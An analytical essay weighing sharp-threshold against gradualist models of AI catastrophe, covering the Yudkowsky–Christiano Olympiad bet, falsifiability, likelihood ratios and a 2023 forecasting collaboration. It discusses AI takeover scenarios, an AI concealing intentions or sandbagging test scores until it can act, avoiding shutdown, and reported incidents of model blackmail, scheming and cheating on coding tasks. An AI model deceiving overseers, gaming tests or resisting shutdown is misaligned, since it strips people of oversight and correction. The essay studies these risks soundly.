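# Observable tests between sharp-threshold and gradualist models of AI risk

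## What do the sharp-threshold and gradualist models claim, and what would test them?

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to surpass people at nearly every mental task, and fear that humanity could then lose control of the world or die out. They disagree about how the danger would arrive. In the sharp-threshold model, there is one narrow point at which AI becomes able to defeat people's attempts to correct it. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend even in situations they did not test, must work the first time beyond that point. In the gradualist model, capability and danger grow through many intermediate systems, whose failures people can see and correct.

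Which model people accept affects what they think should be done now. People who accept the sharp-threshold model often want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, because they think experience with weaker systems cannot show that stronger ones are safe. Gradualists tend to favour building systems, using them and repairing the faults they find, which is how cars and aircraft became safer. The two models need to be tested before the outcome is known, because if the sharp-threshold model is right, nobody would be left to learn the answer. Useful evidence therefore has to come from intermediate observables, which are things that people can measure before a catastrophe has happened or clearly been avoided, and whose probabilities differ between the two models.

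### The models in their authors' words

The fullest statement of the sharp-threshold model is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its central passage is quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a hostile review by the founders of the AI company Mechanize. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the main difficulty is the gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, "on the first try".

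An online supplement to the book illustrates the gap with a co-worker called Bob. A reader posted the passage in the discussion under the computer scientist Boaz Barak's *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose a country is considering making Bob its dictator and first makes him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behavior is little evidence of what he would do in command of an army. An AI that sees no realistic way to take over is in the same position as Bob in the town.

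The standard form of the gradualist model comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) describes two kinds of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world. A fast takeoff looks like a breakthrough inside a small group, while a slow one looks like a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely. He argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. In his view, that AI would already transform the world, giving almost as much economic growth and military power as the best AI could. Incredibly powerful AI would then arrive in a world that very powerful AI had already disrupted. The word "slow" is confusing here, because a slow takeoff means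 that AI has large effects earlier, before anyone has a superintelligence. Christiano also turned the idea into a forecast of how fast world output will double.

Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Alexander explains that speed seemed so important to Yudkowsky and Christiano because a slow takeoff leaves time to test AIs slightly below human ability and to involve governments. A fast takeoff requires the theory to be ready beforehand, without trial and error.

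Barak's answer to the story of Bob is a more recent version of gradualism. He writes that there would be many generations of Bobs, which would do the work of an intern, then of a junior and a senior employee, then perhaps run a real town and a real province, all with real consequences. For the sharp-threshold story to come true, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at its other tasks. Barak considers that very unlikely, though not impossible. He expects failures that grow in size, but allows that people might explain them away, in which case humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

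### Three claims inside one dispute

The sharp-threshold model, as people usually discuss it, bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- (A) Capabilities jump. At some point AI ability rises much faster than its earlier trend.
- (B) The chance to correct mistakes ends at a narrow point.
- (C) Alignment methods that worked before that point fail after it.

The oldest argument is about jumps in capability, and Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. As Alexander summarises it, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, yet only humans developed mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains could lie unused until a small change released them. AI companies, he argues, pursue usefulness directly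 and will pick up such gains as soon as they can. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, Yudkowsky answers that the case still shows something about intelligence itself, namely that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can make many fields accessible at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Alexander concluded that the analogy deserves little weight. That seems right, because it is a single case produced by a very different process, and nobody knows how to convert seven million years of evolution into years of AI research.

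The word "jump" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to an AI's abilities or to their effects. Alexander asks the reader to imagine an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper. The year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Progress was equally fast in both years, and only the effects jumped. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the book's supplement. Adding a little uranium to a pile smoothly raises the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces from just under one to just over one. The reaction dies out below one and runs away above it. Claim A is best kept for jumps in measured ability, with sudden changes in what AI can get away with placed under claim B.

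Yudkowsky's best argument for claim B concerns incentives. An AI that expects to hide only 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because it could still be caught. Once it is certain it can hide everything, it can act. So a smooth improvement in its ability to hide things, perhaps over a matter of hours, could produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a wide middle ground, in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare this to Microsoft, which is hard to shut off or control like a simple tool but could not easily conquer the world. Barak adds that "takeover" lumps together skills such as hacking and weapons biology, which AIs are likely to acquire at different times.

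The incentive argument seems to require an AI that already has its own goals and is content to wait. Barak finds this hard to believe of a series of models M₁, M₂ and so on, because some model Mₙ would have to care only about taking over, identify with its successors, and hide this until one of them could act. Max Harms, who defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, suggests a less demanding possibility. A weak AI may not think about taking over, since such thoughts don't help it get anything. The first AI to scheme seriously might then be the first one able to succeed, and no earlier model would have needed to hide anything. Harms considers it a hard call whether this would happen.

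Harms's suggestion leads into claim C, where most of the real disagreement lies. The supplement concedes that a laboratory could fake an opportunity for takeover and watch what the AI does. It answers that applying the result to a real opportunity depends on a theory of how the AI's mind works, that nobody has tested such a theory in the real case, and that the AI's mind may change a great deal as it grows or builds successors. One participant in the discussion under Barak's post accepted that the two situations differ but denied that this settles much, because a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Barak himself pictures a series of similar problems, with researchers using what they learned from the first n to deal with the next. In the book's story, an AI called Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 processors. Barak does not believe that an alignment technique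 would work one day and fail completely after such a run. Soares has long expected a failure of roughly this type, which he calls the "sharp left turn".

Barak accepts that there will be an "after". He agrees that if AI systems become part of all major infrastructure and then all turn malicious at once, the damage could be extinction-level. The two sides disagree about whether the last step into the "after" will resemble the steps before it.

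### Why smooth progress does not settle the matter

A chart of AI capabilities probably can't decide between the models, though Clara Collier came close to arguing that it could in her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She wrote that if progress is continuous, it follows that people will have more than one shot at aligning a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the inference. Their supplement compares powerful AIs to dragons that somebody tries to enslave. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly hardly matters, because once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". In the discussion under Barak's post, Yudkowsky writes that the gap is between mistakes people can learn from and mistakes where "failure kills the observer", and that crossing it smoothly does not remove the need for methods that work before it to keep working after it. On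 the supplement's page about thresholds, he and Soares say they think a critical threshold will "probably" come, but that their argument requires only that AIs keep improving until they surpass people. Harms notes that they wrote the book's story around an AI that cannot improve itself much, so that readers would not take runaway self-improvement for a premise. He compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. Years of experience with spacecraft would help, but there would still be only one attempt, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible.

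So a person can hold B and C while accepting that capabilities grow smoothly. Smooth growth can also be fast. Harms points to *AI 2027*, in which forecasters extended existing trends and arrived at a scenario where AIs improve themselves and then kill everyone.

Evidence about jumps still has some value. Years of smooth capability curves should weaken the belief that the chance to correct mistakes will end suddenly if that belief rests on an expected jump in capabilities, but much less if it rests on the incentive argument. Conversely, a sudden jump would make both B and C more likely, because it would leave less time to study each new system and widen the gap between the last AI that people tested and the next. It would not establish either, because alignment methods might still work after the jump.

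Barnett and colleagues object to the comparison with dragons because dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth affects how safe they can become. They point instead to language models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them. That is good evidence that correction works on systems that cannot resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares place all of those systems before the gap, so this record is close to what they would expect anyway.

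### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues object most to a reply of that sort. They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should have consequences for the AIs that exist, though they agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable ones about earlier systems.

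Barnett and colleagues take as their example the evidence in the book's supplement. It lists six kinds of incident, including blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in tests, regular cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and conversations that drove users into delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares say these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human, and are also rare in chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because companies trained the models until they produced it. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's home-made cookies are part of a poisoning plot, which is possible but implausible without some specific sign of one.

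This criticism is partly right. If seeing an incident should raise confidence in a theory, not seeing one should lower it, so Yudkowsky and Soares cannot count the six incidents in their favour and also hold that a clean record would have meant nothing. But the two effects need not be equal. Where both theories predict a polite chatbot, politeness is weak evidence for either, and people judge the colleague with the cookies harmless mainly because they already know a lot about colleagues. The two sides dispute that prior knowledge in the case of AI.

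The critics are not quite consistent either. Barnett and colleagues also write that the book's theory would most naturally predict AIs that plot to kill everyone, but that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. Steven Byrnes, who is fairly close to the sharp-threshold view, reports in *Foom & Doom 1* that most alignment researchers place the scenario of a superintelligence bursting into an unprepared world somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". Treating the theory as refuted by evidence conflicts with the complaint that no evidence could refute it. People probably have different parts of the theory in mind. The claim that superintelligence will arrive suddenly in a world much like today's implies a good deal about the years beforehand, whereas B and C imply much less.

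Defenders of the sharp-threshold model reply more generally that falsifiability is relative to a rival theory. If two theories give the same probability to everything that will happen this year, this year's events cannot count against one without counting equally against the other. People who forecast general, goal-directed AI within decades took a risk relative to those who thought it was centuries away, but not relative to a gradualist who forecast the same AI and a good outcome. On this view, a gradualist who calls the sharp-threshold model unfalsifiable must say the same of gradualism.

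The objection is that being compatible with every outcome is not the same as predicting one. Suppose one forecaster says the sky will be green and another says it may or may not be. If it does turn green, the second deserves less credit because he made no prediction. Defenders sometimes add that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. An atom with a half-life of one minute, for example, will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can predict the minute. But physicists have measured the decay law for atoms many times. More often, a sound forecast of the endpoint also yields some forecasts of the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will be next week.

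### Likelihood ratios and bits

A little probability theory shows what is right in both positions. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability that one model gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave to it. Multiply the odds a reader held beforehand by this ratio, and the result is the odds the reader should hold afterwards:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

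The base-2 logarithm of the ratio measures the evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds of the favored model over the other, and two bits quadruple them. A ratio of 1 gives zero bits and leaves the odds unchanged.

Barak expects failures to grow visibly from one generation of AI to the next before any of them is catastrophic. As an illustration, a gradualist might give this a 90% probability, while a holder of the sharp-threshold model, who thinks it could go either way, might give it 50%. If the growing failures appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of gradualism, or about 0.85 bits, and a reader who began at even odds should give gradualism 64%. If they do not appear, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 in favour of the sharp threshold, or about 2.3 bits, and the same reader should give gradualism 17%.

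The observation tests both models, as the relative view of falsifiability implies, but the risks are unequal. The forecaster who said "either way" loses only 0.85 bits each time the bolder forecast comes true and gains a lot when it fails. Those small losses add up, and five independent successes would move even odds to about 19 to 1 in favor of the bolder forecaster. Five AI models from the same few companies, trained in much the same way, would provide much less evidence than five independent tests.

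The supplement to the book has a real example of this. *Will there be warning shots?* answers the question in its title with "Maybe". Yudkowsky and Soares may be right to be unsure, but then neither warning shots nor their absence can do much to support their model, unless a gradualist has committed to an answer and got it wrong.

### Four requirements for a useful observable

A test must be one where the two models forecast different results, and much of the evidence that people bring to the debate doesn't meet this requirement. For example, a steady rise in the length of the tasks that AIs can complete doesn't distinguish the models, because Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this trend in their supplement and find nothing in it that they need to deny. The difference must also concern the claim being tested. An observation can distinguish between forecasts about capability jumps and still provide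 almost no evidence about whether alignment will carry over.

A fair test requires both sides to state their forecasts in advance, because either model can be made to fit nearly any outcome afterward. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that, whatever fast takeoff occurred, someone could look back, find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one, and call the whole thing gradual. Similarly, an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. He is right that "there will be precursors" is too vague to test unless the forecaster says how large their effects will be and how far ahead they will appear. His own side should meet the same standard, since it drew up its list of six incidents after they had happened. Yudkowsky and Christiano did look for predictions to bet on, with limited success. When Barak asked whether any evidence from current AIs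 could change expectations, one participant named two results that would have shifted theirs, though probably not their overall conclusion. One was failure rates near zero on safety tests within the models' abilities, with no wrongful refusals, no deleted codebases and no lies in the models' written reasoning. The other was a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019.

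A useful test must give its result before the threshold, if there is one. The direct test of claim C is to give an AI a real opportunity to take over and see whether it declines, an experiment everyone wants to avoid. Some other tests can give only one of their possible results in time. Christiano forecast that world output would double over four years before it first doubled within one year. People will see the four-year doubling if it comes, but if it doesn't, they may find out only when the faster growth is already under way. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until the world ended.

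Finally, the measurement has to stay reliable as AI improves. Regulation can keep a working technology out of the economic statistics for years, making progress look slower than it is. Repeated training against a safety test can lower the failure rate on the test without removing the cause, and another commenter on Barak's post warned that researchers who try to drive such rates to zero will mistake each reduction for progress. An AI with a reason to mislead is a harder problem. Alexander describes an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. It thinks it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best strategy is to hide its ability for a year. During that year its test scores would look like a slowdown, which a gradualist would find reassuring. An observable that depends on the AI's cooperation therefore needs a separate check on whether the AI was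 trying.

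## What happened when the two sides looked for a prediction to bet on?

In their written exchange of 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours looking for something to bet on. By early 2022 they had settled on one question, whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky thought this twice as likely as Christiano did, and he won the bet in July 2025.

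Christiano pressed for bets. Yudkowsky had argued that people who extrapolate smooth trends keep failing to foresee events such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top Go professional in 2016, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Christiano answered that neither had surprised him much, and that nobody could check either man's claim without forecasts recorded beforehand. He offered to bet on the economic value of language models, benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries or the price of computing power. He let Yudkowsky pick the question and expected to come out ahead on average regardless of the choice.

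### Why the other candidates failed

Yudkowsky had few unusual forecasts to bet on for the next several years. If a measure had followed a trend for two years, he would not predict a break in the third. He expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which. In 2015, for example, he could not have named Go as the game where progress was about to speed up. To bet against Christiano then, he would have needed a portfolio of bets covering everything that might jump.

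Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster in the conversation, pointed out that they could arrange this by betting on whether results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, would exceed Christiano's forecast, or on how many of six benchmarks would. Christiano agreed to any method of counting. Yudkowsky still held back because he suspected that Christiano would give the same figure as a good professional forecaster, which would probably be Yudkowsky's figure too.

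Christiano's argument is stronger on this point. The belief that surprises are more common than trend-followers think concerns frequency, so people can test it by counting surprises, without knowing beforehand which trend will break. And if the two men would give the same figure for every trend, then, as Christiano said, Yudkowsky cannot claim a better track record on trends.

Yudkowsky offered one general forecast, that the time AI takes to go from first performing a narrow task competently to surpassing the best humans would keep shrinking, as he thought it had from chess to Go. But Christiano also expected such periods to last years rather than decades in future. Yudkowsky expected that if somebody later collected the data, each of them would say he had predicted it.

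Other ideas failed for much the same reason. Christiano did not expect an AI to pass a demanding Turing test, in which a capable judge tries to tell it from a human, until world output was doubling within four years. Yudkowsky did not expect it until the final stage before AI takes over. Neither expected it in an ordinary year, so the test gave them nothing to bet on.

They came closer to a bet on the design of language models. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3's successors would need at least one large design change before they properly understood what was going on. Christiano expected bigger models with routine improvements to be enough. To bet, they had to agree on which changes counted as large. Christiano listed several, and Yudkowsky classed most of them as large or borderline. Christiano noted that, by that standard, large changes were already arriving more than once a year, so another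 one would not show much. Yudkowsky was also unwilling to describe the changes he had in mind because he did not want anyone to make them.

Yudkowsky later listed three things that he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own:

- programmers of average ability earning $10 million a year
- $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model
- world output doubling within some four-year period before the world ends

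Christiano disowned the first two. He did not expect many programmers ever to be paid $10 million, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model before people had faced the alignment problem. His own rough figure of $10 trillion covered the whole effort of building transformative AI, including chip factories, data centres and research. Yudkowsky had guessed that spending on that scale was perhaps 20 times likelier in Christiano's world, so seeing it would provide about 4.3 bits of evidence, but neither of them expected to see it early enough to be useful. Yudkowsky also said that an outside observer should start to lean slightly towards Christiano once a single project passed $50 billion. That would be weaker evidence, but it could appear much earlier.

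Christiano was happy to bet on the third item, his own forecast, but Yudkowsky could win only when the world was about to end.

Most of the candidates were lopsided in this way. Yudkowsky said that if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could copy itself completely, including the mining and chipmaking, the world would clearly be following Christiano's model. But he complained that such a test "only allows you to be right". In his own model, the years before the threshold look fairly ordinary, so the events that would favour him come last. Christiano listed signs that would make him think Yudkowsky was right. AI might look very capable yet add little economic value, the AI industry might grow slowly, or Google might automate much of its own work with little effect outside the company. He admitted that these would need a lot of work before anyone could bet on them.

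### The Olympiad bet

The prediction that Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually bet on came up in November 2021, in a discussion among readers of the published exchange. Christiano expected powerful AI to come mostly from training on human behaviour, and was less hopeful about programs that prove theorems. Yudkowsky thought existing theorem-proving methods were odd enough that somebody might greatly improve them. He said he "would not be surprised at all" by a run of startling results in 2023 and an Olympiad gold in 2024.

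Christiano estimated about a 1% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024, and under 4% that one would by the end of 2025. A reader mentioned that the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 8% for the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest to build an AI that could win gold. Yudkowsky doubled this and said "at least 16%".

Christiano then went through ten past Olympiads and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. He thought gold was probably out of its reach in four and tough but possible in another four, and he could imagine it winning gold in the other two. He had forgotten how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold. An AI would also have four annual attempts and would need a favorable set of problems in only one of them. He raised his probability of an AI winning gold to 8%, but kept his probability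 of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years at 4%.

Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could win gold within its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. They dropped the Grand Challenge's rule that the program must be open-source. Silver or bronze would not count, because Christiano thought those much more likely, at perhaps 20%. An AI reached the silver standard in July 2024, which therefore did not affect the bet. A year later OpenAI and Google both reached gold, and a prediction market on the question paid out after Christiano confirmed the result.

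### How much evidence the bet could provide

The bet is a good place to see likelihood ratios at work, because both forecasts are numbers and the outcome is clear.

If an AI wins gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or 1 bit for Yudkowsky.

If no AI wins gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095, or about 0.13 bits for Christiano.

Christiano rounded the second figure to an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain about eight times as much as he could lose, but by his own estimate he would lose five times out of six. Suppose that his 16% was exactly right. The evidence he could expect in advance was then

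(0.16 × 1) − (0.84 × 0.13) ≈ 0.05 bits.

An average of 0.05 bits per bet is very little evidence. A reader who starts at even odds needs log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits to reach odds of 20 to 1, which would take about 87 independent bets of the same kind. If Yudkowsky's probability was right, he would win about 14 of them and lose the other 73. If Christiano's 8% was right instead, each bet would provide about 0.04 bits in his favor on average, and he would need about 106. The two had searched at length and found only one.

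The bets would provide more evidence if the forecasts were further apart. In the earlier illustration of growing failures, the forecasts were 90% and 50%. If the gradualist's 90% is right, such a question provides about 0.53 bits of evidence on average, and eight independent ones would be enough. Rare events make poor bets because both sides expect nothing to happen and are mostly right. When a rare event does happen, it can provide far more evidence than anyone expected. Yudkowsky's single bit was about 20 times the average he could have hoped for.

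Christiano first wrote that anyone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won the bet. A reader objected that this was much too strong and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the sentence to a footnote. He said that he and Yudkowsky had each spent a few hours at most thinking about the Olympiad. He added that people want to compare their models of AI, and that these guesses were an imperfect stand-in for those models.

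The other forecasts in that discussion are a further reason not to treat Yudkowsky's better score as evidence that the sharp-threshold model did better than gradualism. One reader wrote that most people working in deep learning would probably go higher than 16%, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy. Another reader gave 30%. A play-money market on the question stood at 58% until someone bet it down to 40%. A forecast of 40% beat Yudkowsky's by 1.3 bits and Christiano's by 2.3, and it required no theory about sharp thresholds. A gradualist who knew more about automated mathematics could have beaten them both.

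### What the result means for takeoff

Christiano also said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. That takes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 2.3 or about 1.2 bits, slightly more than the bet itself awarded to Yudkowsky. These figures imply that he thought gold was about 13% likely if takeoff would be hard and about 6% likely otherwise. By the same figures, if no AI had won, he would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to about 28%.

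He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". If one field can leap forward once a laboratory takes it seriously, other abilities might too. He also expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, doubling the odds, or 1 bit of evidence. That change concerns when AI arrives, so a gradualist can accept it without abandoning gradualism.

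At the same time, Christiano gave several reasons why the bet would be poor evidence about continuity. He had never worked on theorem proving and was testing a hunch. The field had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there could not be evidence against extrapolating trends. His argument for smooth progress was about crowded fields, and investment in theorem proving had been low. Theorem proving also mattered little to the economy, so it was a poor guide to whether companies would invest heavily in valuable uses of AI before the final stage. He said plenty of other questions would bear on these points, but he and Yudkowsky had not found one they disagreed on.

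These are good reasons, and Christiano gave them three years before he lost. But they are hard to reconcile with his plan to move from 30% to 50%, which is a large change to base on results in a neglected field. He had also said that his update would be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. An AI won gold in only one of the four years, and the winning systems failed on the last problem that year, which counted as the hardest under his rules.

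The result seems to give a neutral reader at most half a bit of evidence for jumps in capability. It has almost no bearing on whether the chance to correct mistakes ends suddenly, or on whether alignment methods will carry over to more capable systems. The bet mainly tested whether progress would be slow, rather than whether takeoff would be smooth. When the market paid out in 2025, one reader remarked that they had lost track of which models had produced the disagreement. Another recalled that people used to conflate slow progress with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

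### A larger search in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, later ran a much more systematic search. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

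Eleven of the participants were sceptics, who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and many were safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of this group.

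The work lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read each other's arguments, spoke in pairs by video call and helped produce about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. The organisers turned the best ideas into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030.

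The debate persuaded hardly anyone. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that drop owed little to the debate, since three of the six people who lowered their figures said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the other group used, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed.

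### Two ways to score a question

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways, and both are useful well beyond this study.

A question's value of information is how much a person expects its answer to change their own belief. In the report's example, Alice gives a 20% probability to catastrophe by 2100. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her probability of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. She therefore expects to learn about 0.015 bits from the answer, which is 2% of what she would learn from an oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen. Even so, the question would have been among the best that the concerned group found.

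The value of discrimination is how much two people expect learning the answer to a question to reduce their disagreement. Suppose Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think that "transformative" growth from AI by 2030 would probably lead to extinction, and that without such growth there is little danger of it. Their disagreement is then almost entirely about the growth, so they will nearly agree once they know whether it has happened. The value can also be negative, because learning the answer may drive two people further apart if they interpret it in opposite ways or only one of them thinks it matters.

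The two scores come apart easily. A question can matter a great deal to one side and do nothing to settle the argument.

### The best shared question

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%.

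| | Blake's probability of catastrophe | Yael's probability of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To find the expected gap, the researchers combined Blake's and Yael's forecasts into a single 22% chance of a yes. They report that the best question available, which would take seven years to resolve, would shrink the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7, so the reduction is small either way.

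The expected agreement comes from the more likely answer, no, which would reassure Yael a little, rather than from both of them moving toward a middle position. A yes would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot also expect a better than 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of a person's possible future estimates has to equal the present one. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found these abilities, a change of more than 3 bits, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. As with the Olympiad bet, the expected update was small, but the unlikely result would cause a large one.

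The Forecasting Research Institute adds that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would shrink the disagreement much, because if one did, they would already disagree less. This argument doesn't always hold. Alice and Bob disagree a lot, and a single question would shrink their disagreement substantially, but only because they disagree almost as strongly about what will happen by 2030. The real groups mostly didn't disagree that strongly about 2030, and differed instead over what near-term events would mean for the decades afterwards.

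The search was also limited. Participants gave most questions only about ten minutes, and nobody asked how their views would change if several surprising things happened together. Several unlikely answers could change people's views much more than any single one, though how much more depends on how independent the answers are.

### Questions that turned out not to matter

Economic growth was a weak crux. The concerned group's median probability that growth in the United States would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 10%. Yet the median member of each group expected to learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from the answer. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and the risk, and some pointed out that the American economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI.

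For the concerned group, the most informative question in the study was whether growth would exceed 15% in a single year before 2070. But this question was among the worst for bringing the groups together, and its answer may be more than 40 years away. One concerned participant would have become less worried after such a year, reasoning that if humanity had survived it, very powerful AI had probably arrived without killing everyone.

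Progress in mathematics was no better as a test. The sceptics gave a median probability of 20% that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10%. The ratio was two to one, as in the Olympiad bet, but this time the sceptics gave the higher figure. AI has since solved well-known open problems, so the sceptics will probably get a little credit for their forecast. It would be strange to conclude from this that AI is less dangerous, and hardly anyone in the study would. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing about the risk from the answer, and the median concerned participant expected to learn very little.

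Each group most wanted to know whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' best question was whether superforecasters would come to put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or higher. The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would keep theirs the same. No other question was expected to push the groups so far apart. Such questions are of little use to a neutral reader, who would need to know what had changed the experts' minds.

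### A dispute about size

The two camps in this study disagreed about how large the risk is, which is a separate question from whether the sharp-threshold or gradualist model is right. Someone can believe in a sharp threshold and think AI will not reach it this century, while a gradualist can think that people will see plenty of failures and still not fix them in time. The list of five alignment researchers included both Christiano and Soares, who disagree about takeoff but counted here as authorities for the same camp. Because the study did not ask participants to tell the two models apart, the small expected reduction in the gap does not show that near-term evidence is useless for that purpose.

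Some of their reasons do touch on it, however. Within the concerned group, people disagreed about what it would mean if METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. One participant would add ten percentage points to their estimate, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Another would be a bit less worried, because evaluators good enough to reveal such behaviour by 2030 would give people a useful warning. The second participant is reasoning like a gradualist, who thinks people may be able to correct a danger they can see. A study comparing the two models would sort participants by that difference and ask what they expect to happen between the first sign of a dangerous ability and the first serious attempt to use it.

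### The scores so far

Rosenberg (2025) published a version of the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle of the original report referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, which the journal version changed to "limits". Most of the study's questions will not have answers until 2030, so nobody can yet say which group forecast better.

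The study grew out of a 2022 tournament in which the same institute asked a larger group of superforecasters and experts about many risks. One question was when an AI would first win Olympiad gold. The superforecasters said 2035 and the experts said 2030, but it happened in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

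This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve. It should also somewhat reduce confidence in the sceptics' 0.1% estimate, which rested partly on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median for the concerned group was 2045. But the experts also underestimated how fast AI would improve, and progress may still be smooth even if it is faster than everyone forecast.

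## Does a break in the capability curve favour the sharp-threshold model?

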